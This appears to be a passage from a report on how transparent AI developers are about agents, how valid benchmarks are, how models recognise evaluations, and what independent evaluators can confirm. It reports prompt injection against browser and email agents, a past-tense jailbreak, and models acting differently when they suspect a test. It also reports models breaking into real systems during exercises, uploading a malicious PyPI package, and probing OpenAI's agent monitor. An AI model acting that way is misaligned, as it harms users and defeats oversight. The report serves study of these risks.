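System cards mostly describe models, but many people now use agents built on them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers had published about these agents by 31 December 2025. It covers 30 general-purpose agents, chosen from 95 candidates, that were open to the public and had either a large audience or a major developer. Twelve were chat assistants with tools, five operated a browser or computer, and 13 were platforms for businesses to build their own agents.

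The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in total, and found nothing for 227. Most of these gaps (135) were among the 240 entries on safety, testing and social impact, eight for each agent. The business platforms were missing 66% of these entries, the browser agents 60% and the chat assistants 44%.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and the researchers found evidence of outside testing for just three. Developers had published capability scores for nine agents, so some had reported how well their agent works but not how safe it is.

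Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents. They labelled missing items "none found" to distinguish them from items they could confirm didn't exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. Some of the other developers may well have run safety tests and kept the results private.

An agent can fail in ways that a test of its underlying model would never reveal, so extensive testing of the model, which a developer might cite, is not a substitute for testing the agent. Testing the models is still useful. Almost all the agents outside the big AI companies and China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so thorough tests of those few models reveal weaknesses that many products share.

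Suppose the model inside Marlow, the email assistant from the earlier examples, nearly always refuses when a user asks for help with fraud. Marlow then opens an email containing a fake invoice and a hidden instruction to pay it. The user hasn't asked for anything harmful. Whether Marlow pays depends on three things that the model alone doesn't determine: whether Marlow treats text in an email as a command, whether it has access to the payment service, and whether it needs the user's approval to pay.

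In 2025, security researchers found that Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, could treat malicious text on a web page as a command, and that a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected. Comet carries out a whole task without stopping for approval, so the user has little chance to catch the mistake. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself.

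On business platforms, it may not be clear who should do the testing. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets companies build agents on OpenAI's models. OpenAI can test the model but doesn't know what each company will build. HubSpot controls the platform but can't foresee every use, and the business that sets up the agent can't inspect the model. HubSpot reported that an outside firm had tried to break into the system, but didn't report the firm's methods or findings.

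The GPT-6 Astra card's later appendix on dots at least puts some information about an agent in the same document as the results for the model it runs on.

### What happens after release

Even a full test of the finished agent would only estimate how often it fails in real use. To calculate the actual rate, outsiders would need the number of failures and how much people used the product. Fifty wrong payments by Marlow would be alarming out of a thousand, but much less so out of ten million.

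Developers rarely publish either number. In the Transparency Index, companies earned on average only 25% of the points for usage data, and none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Anthropic did better than most of its large rivals, partly because it had published an analysis of a million conversations with its Claude models.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) concentrates on this period after release. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reviewed more than 150 documents to assess the progress of 13 organisations, among them OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI, but not xAI. It looked at four practices:

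- sharing information about usage
- enabling and sharing research on effects on society
- reporting incidents and policy violations
- sharing feedback from users

Smith (2026) explains in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that the assessors divided these into 19 smaller activities. An earlier report, Partnership on AI's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, gives examples of information that would be useful, such as usage by country and industry or the total time people spend chatting.

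The leading organisations made "significant" progress on usage information and "moderate" progress on the other three practices. The other organisations made only "limited" progress on reporting incidents. For usage information, the nonprofit's summary rates them as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another, which makes that rating hard to rely on. The ratings also describe progress since 2025, so a company that started with almost nothing could make significant progress and still publish very little.

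Partnership on AI concluded that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. For example, developers report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the extent of other misuse is unknown.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that academics and nonprofits test for bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers do. But only the developer can report with authority where the training data came from, who moderated the content or what the model cost to build. The same is true of the total number of conversations or payments, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

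### How xAI can score both 14 and 80

The Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points out of 100, while *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave it about 80%, level with Microsoft and Anthropic. Both studies are about transparency and appeared in December 2025, so at first sight their scores appear to conflict.

The Atlas measures how completely public documents describe a model. Its software searches the web for information on each topic, such as jailbreaks or training data. Three language models then decide by majority vote whether each topic is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

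| | Transparency Index | Transparency Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| xAI model | Grok 3 | Documents reviewed include those for Grok 4.1 |
| Source of information | Company reports, or public documents for companies that sent none | Public documents only |
| Who scores | Two researchers | Three language models |
| Scale | Point or no point | Detailed, mentioned or absent |
| Weight of training data, computing power and other inputs | 34% | 20% |
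| Weight of risks, safety tests and safeguards in the model | 10% | 49% |

The obvious explanation is that the Atlas weights topics differently. Grok 3 earned nothing for training data, usage or monitoring after release, which count for much less in the Atlas or not at all. Most of its 14 points were for basic documents and policies, including four for how xAI released the model and three for its rules on acceptable use.

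But the weighting can't explain the whole gap. Grok 3 also earned none of the Index's ten points for risks and safeguards, the topics that the Atlas weights most heavily. If xAI had published nothing on them for its later models either, its Atlas score could not have exceeded 51%, even with full marks for everything else.

Either xAI had published more about safety by then or the Atlas's criteria are easier to meet, and probably both. In November 2025 xAI released a model card for Grok 4.1 that, according to Mamirov and colleagues, concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses. But Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, a later model, as the first Grok with extensive documentation. If they are right, xAI scored about 80% for documents that experienced readers considered thin.

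There is also reason to doubt the Atlas's scoring. Mamirov and colleagues don't report how often the language models' labels matched a person's judgement. When Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for evidence, it found many things the researchers had missed, but experts had to remove material that only looked relevant. The Atlas has no such expert check. Meta's scores show a similar gap, with 31 in the Index and about 80% in one of the Atlas's charts.

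The Atlas is more useful for finding topics that developers neglect than for ranking companies. Across the 50 models, developers lost 148 of the 200 points available for information about deceptive behaviour. They also lost 124 of 200 for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 of 200 for child safety. Even if the software was too generous, these topics would still be poorly documented.

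Neither score measures how safe xAI's models are or how good its safety practices are, which the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to grade. The Index's separate points for publishing code and prompts are the most useful evidence for someone who wants to check xAI's tests. Grok 3 earned none of these points, and the Atlas has no equivalent category.

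## Why evaluation evidence is missing or withheld

A developer that publishes no result for a risk may lack good evidence or may be keeping it private. These problems need different remedies. For example, a law requiring Marlow's developer to publish all its payment fraud tests would achieve little if the developer had never run a good one.

Outsiders often can't tell why an evaluation result is missing, because the gap looks the same whatever the reason. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500. Both benchmarks have become too easy to show differences between the best models, which is a sensible reason to drop them. But a developer could also leave out a score to save money or to make its model look better.

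### Why good evidence is hard to produce

Bengio and colleagues trace the evaluation gap between test results and real use to three limitations of current tests. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they're meant to, for instance because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Good scores also don't guarantee good behaviour in use. In one study they cite, models that researchers had trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Finally, testers can't think of every way a system might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

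A developer can run into all three problems while being completely open about its results.

### Tests that measure something else

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers design benchmarks. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those about language model benchmarks, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded how its designers defined what they wanted to measure, chose the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

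| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A widely agreed definition, among those with any definition | 52.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

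The other 47.8% of definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two developers could both report progress on it while measuring different things. Designers' choice of questions can also limit how far a result generalizes. A mathematics exam taken without calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles awkward ones.

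Some of these judgements were subjective. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The figure for uncertainty estimates is probably the most reliable, because a paper either includes them or doesn't. The review covers only published research up to 2024, so it can't show whether developers' private tests are better or worse.

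A benchmark could be valid even if its designers never showed that it was. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at the scores themselves. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

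Capability benchmarks mostly correlated with each other, but reasoning benchmarks correlated about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks. Safety benchmarks were less consistent. Among those for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was often close to zero or negative. Across a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring method predicted correlation better than a shared subject.

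In one question from BBQ, the most widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. For recent commercial releases, BBQ is often the only bias test whose results developers report.

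As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies, so weak agreement between the safety benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly made. Either way, if Marlow does well on one bias test, its developer has little basis for a claim about bias in general.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A valid test also stops being useful for comparisons once all the best models do about equally well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this saturation and measured it for 60 benchmarks. Their index is

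S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap (roughly, the size of gap that chance alone would often produce). The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap and close to 0 when it couldn't. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which the team classes as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the team calculates the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the team treats each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 92% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%. Treated as 100 questions, the test has a standard error of about four points and an index of 0.78, so it counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the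 index is practically zero. When the team used the actual number of questions for every benchmark, the benchmarks' order stayed much the same, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band out of five. The index is therefore a good guide to which benchmarks are most saturated, but weak evidence that nearly half are saturated.

Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, or that they have seen the answers. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks in their review reused data from earlier ones, which makes it more likely that the questions were in a model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant code in training. Some of the test's automatic checks also rejected correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping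 questions secret slows saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private.

Saturation is a bigger problem when a developer wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous, because this requires a test that the model fails. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the upper confidence bound was 60 hours.

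The estimate also depends on which tasks are included. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. METR thinks the model's high scores on those tasks were legitimate, though the drop looks like a sign of contamination.

Harder tasks are difficult to add. In the discussion around *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, someone from METR's side explained that long tasks take more than money to make, and that models seem to have partly saturated one new set while it was still in development. The upper bound for these models is missing because the tests that would establish it don't exist yet, not because anyone is withholding it.

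### Models that recognise tests

Suppose Marlow behaves perfectly in a simulated inbox because something about the emails reveals that the inbox is simulated. The developer would have a genuine result, but it would not show how Marlow treats real customers.

Models can spot many tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

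These figures show what models can do when asked, not whether they do it unprompted or act on the result. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble a developer's traffic. Models also judged conversations written by Claude models to be more realistic than others.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, measures models' ability to recognise tests separately from how often they mention, unprompted, that they might be being tested. The second figure can be much lower. Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected a test in about 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's tests, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). Models don't write down everything that affects their answers, so 9% is a minimum for how often it suspected a test.

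Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. However, the episodes differed in other ways, and the ones that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response, guessed that it was expected to go ahead for the evaluation, and did so.

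Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion that it is being tested avoid that problem, but their results conflict too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which researchers added or removed statements about being tested from models' written reasoning, with little or no effect on the answers. It also cites a study in which altering models' internal signals of test awareness changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied by model.

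Recognising a test can make a model behave worse. Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that they had been told were simulated. It then built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake, which makes it hard to know how many of those actions they would have taken against a target they believed was real.

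So test results may make a model seem safer or more dangerous than it is. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that none of the four Claude models tested sabotaged research unprompted. When asked, all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so the institute advises caution about the result. Making the tests more realistic may not solve this, because nobody yet uses AI in some dangerous situations, and a model that meets one has good reason to suspect a test.

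### Too little time and too many versions

Some failures take longer to appear than the time available for testing. Anthropic ran a new 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview's behaviour before using it more widely as an internal agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after this review, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on a network are hard to examine in a day. Longer testing can delay a release, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that delays may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

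More testing time helps only if testers look for the right problems. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has now added one, but expects that other gaps remain and describes building representative tests of this kind as an open research problem.

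Even a good test applies only to the version tested. Li and colleagues published their results in September 2026, and the newest models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. If Marlow's developer changes its tools every two weeks, the results of a month-long trial will always describe an older version.

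Testers also sometimes change the system on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute runs cybersecurity tests with some safety filters off to find out what a model could do for an attacker, so the results don't describe the public product.

### Reasons for keeping evidence private

Developers also hold much evidence that they don't publish. They usually argue that openness would help rivals or attackers. In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of the model's technical report. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers can have legitimate reasons to withhold details of training data, including intellectual property, competition and security, but add that secrecy can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

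**Trade secrets** are a good reason to withhold how a model was made, because a competitor could copy the method. They can also justify withholding a private test that took months to build, or unusual software for getting the best performance from a model. They rarely justify withholding the basic facts about a test. A rival can't build Marlow just by knowing that its developer set the temperature to 1, ran each question five times and tested the version from 3 May, yet the public record usually lacks such details.

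**Information that would help attackers** deserves stronger protection because publishing it could harm people outside the company. A developer shouldn't publish detailed questions about making a pathogen, or a working method for bypassing its filters before it has fixed the weakness. It can still publish how many attacks it tried, who carried them out and how many succeeded. Success rates for each topic could show attackers which filter is weakest, so a developer might reasonably delay publishing them until it has fixed the weaknesses.

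Developers don't always treat attack records as too dangerous to release. Anthropic published the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, so that others could study it. Developers also have a good reason to keep harmless test questions secret, since future models might otherwise train on them, but that doesn't justify hiding the score or the method.

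**Legal liability** gives developers a reason to withhold test results, though they are unlikely to say so publicly. If Marlow's developer publishes a test showing that 2% of payments go to the wrong account, a customer who loses money could use it to argue that the company knew about the fault. The developer could fairly object that a competitor with the same fault and no published test would be safer from lawsuits. This concern might justify keeping lawyers' advice or details of a pending court case confidential, but it doesn't justify hiding a known failure rate from customers deciding whether to trust Marlow with their money.

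Fear of liability can also keep companies from producing evidence, because they can avoid learning about a fault by not testing for it. It is uncertain how courts will treat such cases. According to Bengio and colleagues, harm can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice, partly because full information about how companies manage risk isn't public.

**Cost** explains missing tests better than missing details about completed tests. Designing long tasks, hiring experts and reviewing transcripts can be expensive, and a small company may reasonably do less than OpenAI. Running existing benchmarks is much cheaper. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips for their whole study, not counting any fees for access to commercial models. Publishing the settings of a completed test costs almost nothing if the developer saved them. Checking documents for dangerous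 or private material takes staff time, so cost is a better excuse for delaying the publication of thousands of transcripts than for leaving out a line about the output limit.

The lack of reward for openness may explain more of the missing evaluation evidence than any need for secrecy. The large American developers scored in the middle of the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. Once a company has disclosed enough to avoid bad publicity, further disclosure brings few extra customers.

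This is a plausible guess, but Wan and colleagues didn't test it. The five companies they have in mind (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored in the middle group without being members. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, so fear of a poor ranking didn't stop its decline.

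The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions before they buy. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as focused on businesses, scored far lower. IBM's 95 points show that a company can disclose nearly everything the Index covers and stay in business. IBM may have less to lose than OpenAI because fewer rivals are trying to copy its models, but this matters much more for training methods than for test settings. A lack of reward for disclosure doesn't give a developer a reason to keep any particular fact secret, so customers or governments could change its behaviour by asking for more.

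### When the two explanations are hard to separate

Suppose Marlow's developer runs an excellent test of how well Marlow detects payment fraud. Experts write realistic invoices, and the graders don't know which version they are marking. Marlow catches 94% of the fakes, and the developer publishes the score. A year later, a researcher asks for the system prompt, the tool settings and the exact version, but nobody saved them.

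The developer tested the system properly and isn't hiding anything, but its evidence is incomplete because it didn't save the test settings. A disclosure law couldn't recover them, though a record-keeping requirement could have preserved them. If the developer still has the old model, it can test it again, but it can't confirm that the new set-up matches the original. It also can't tell whether next year's score of 96% reflects a better product or a different configuration. Some of the blanks that Reuel and colleagues found in public benchmark results may be settings that nobody saved, and others may be settings that a developer saved but never published.

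Saved records can be valuable even when nobody knows what is in them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and reported three incidents. A few weeks later, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which included a fourth incident from January 2026. If it had deleted those transcripts, it might never have learned of that incident.

If the developer saves everything and sends a full report on Marlow's weaknesses to a government institute but publishes nothing, it is withholding existing evidence from the public. The arrangement may still make people safer if officials read the report carefully and can demand changes. But officials may not check the report, and customers can't find out whether they have.

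The developer could defend sending some parts of the report, such as working attacks on Marlow's filters, only to officials. It would have no such defence for concealing that the test took place, which version it covered, how often Marlow failed or what the company decided as a result. It could publish those facts, outline what it had left out and why, and name the institute that holds the rest. The institute could then publicly vouch for the withheld details, which STREAM already allows.

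## What independent evaluators can and cannot confirm

If Marlow's developer shows its records only to an outside evaluator, customers have to rely on what the evaluator tells them. How much they learn depends on whether the evaluator tested Marlow, reviewed the developer's own evidence about it, or audited whether the developer followed its safety policy. People call all of these "assessments", but a good result supports a different claim in each case.

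### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Evaluators need access to the system they are testing, preferably the version the developer plans to release. Some tests also need a version without filters, or access to the model's written reasoning. METR published summaries of its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI describes this kind of work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. For GPT-5, the teams covered areas such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

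Evaluators can also test safeguards. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. If they had found none, that would have shown only that two skilled people couldn't beat this version of the monitor in three weeks, not that OpenAI's own tests were sound.

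An evaluator reviewing a developer's evidence needs the full report, the data behind it and a chance to question staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. A favorable review supports the claim that the developer's conclusion follows from its evidence.

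A reviewer can also accept a developer's conclusion but reject the argument for it. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed about the risk but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but later evidence, including the results of its own tests, persuaded it.

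Reviewers depend on the developer for their data. If Marlow's developer left the worst week of payment errors out of the files, a reviewer might never notice.

An audit compares what a company did with what its policy, or sometimes the law, required. The auditor therefore needs test results and records of decisions, such as who approved a release and what they knew at the time. It must also be able to ask for records the company didn't offer. A clean audit supports the claim that the developer kept its promises, but those promises may have been weak. If Marlow's policy requires testing the payment tool once a year, the developer can pass an audit while changing the tool every two weeks.

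METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, examined whether Anthropic had applied one of its own thresholds correctly, though it was not a full audit. METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A developer can therefore be right that its models are safe enough and still be wrong about whether they have crossed a threshold in its own policy.

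### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. They use "auditing" broadly, to include checking a company's safety claims and judging its systems and practices against outside standards.

At AAL-1, the best existing practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, they take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so auditors can't rule out that a company has hidden something important.

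A higher level means only more confidence in the findings, so an AAL-2 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers no more than about a year behind the state of the art, and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. They also want conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An audit of Marlow, for example, might expire when the developer connects the payment service.

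Several people who wrote the paper work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to carry out such audits. That is a reason to be careful with its recommendation that companies commission more audits, but its point about trust doesn't depend on who makes it.

### What AEF-1 requires of evaluators

The levels describe what an auditor can establish, while AEF-1 covers the conditions under which evaluators work. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under Requirement 5.4, for example, evaluators must publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

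The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, treats security flaws and behavioural flaws differently. Transluce usually tells the developer first about a security flaw that has a specific fix. If the system is already public, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer delay while the developer works on the problem. For behavioural flaws, such as flattery or deception, it decides case by case whether to give advance notice, because there may be no quick fix and customers may be better off knowing about them.

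The policy makes an exception for binding agreements with developers, so as Transluce reads it, an evaluator can meet the requirement and still sign a contract that stops it from publishing a flaw. It is therefore important for readers to know what the contract says. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to describe its working conditions in its forthcoming report on OpenAI. If other evaluators did the same, readers could compare how much freedom each had.

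### What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses the questions, who can block publication and who can redact the report.

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may worry about losing the next contract. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units companies use to bill for model use). METR also secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably manage without fees. But it can't do this work without access that only the developer can grant.

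The developer also decides whether to invite an evaluator. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the large developers' industry group, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". The developer may then limit what invited evaluators examine. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication. A company can have good reasons to set priorities, but it could also steer evaluators away from its weakest point.

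A developer that can veto an evaluator's report could allow only favourable reports to appear. Redaction does less damage, as long as the evaluator can say that it happened and whether it affected the conclusions. If the evaluator can't say this, readers can't tell whether a report is thin because the evidence was weak or because the developer removed some of the evidence.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements in autumn 2026

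In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised the same kind of access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out pilots with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Notable condition |
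|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but within that run |
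| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The OpenAI pilots are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and a large number of past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

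In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Both restrictions matter most for an audit, because casual conversations may reveal problems missing from the official record. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

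The agreements have some useful protections. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and facilities, and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, who may publicly explain the limits on their work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

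Goodfire has a different role, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares to contract work. The comparison seems fair, since Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. This could make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little independent confirmation. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a whole, partly because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

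METR has a stronger formal position at Anthropic than any of OpenAI's assessors has at OpenAI. But METR's first big report from inside Anthropic shows that a developer can withhold a lot even without a veto.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change was due to AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. By the distinctions above, this was mainly a review of the developer's evidence, although METR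 set its own question.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace, and its team wasn't unanimous. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That claim is broader, because much research doesn't consist of well-specified tasks.

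Part of the estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for METR's analytical choices, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

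Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in general terms which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Still, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

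The hidden evidence doesn't seem to have made METR much surer of the overall rate. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3, which is hardly narrower than the benchmark analysis's range of 1.1 to 2.9, although the two ranges measure different things. The redactions probably undermine the 80% figure more. Benchmark scores can show that progress sped up, but not whether AI, better hiring or something else caused it, and readers can't see some of the evidence METR used to choose between these explanations.

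Anthropic measured its progress and recorded the results, and METR checked them, but most of the important evidence remained unpublished. Readers can't repeat the analysis, so they have to rely on METR's expert judgment of that evidence. The assessment also isn't a clean test of employee-like access, because METR began work two months before Anthropic announced the terms of that access.

### Does a redacted review add anything?

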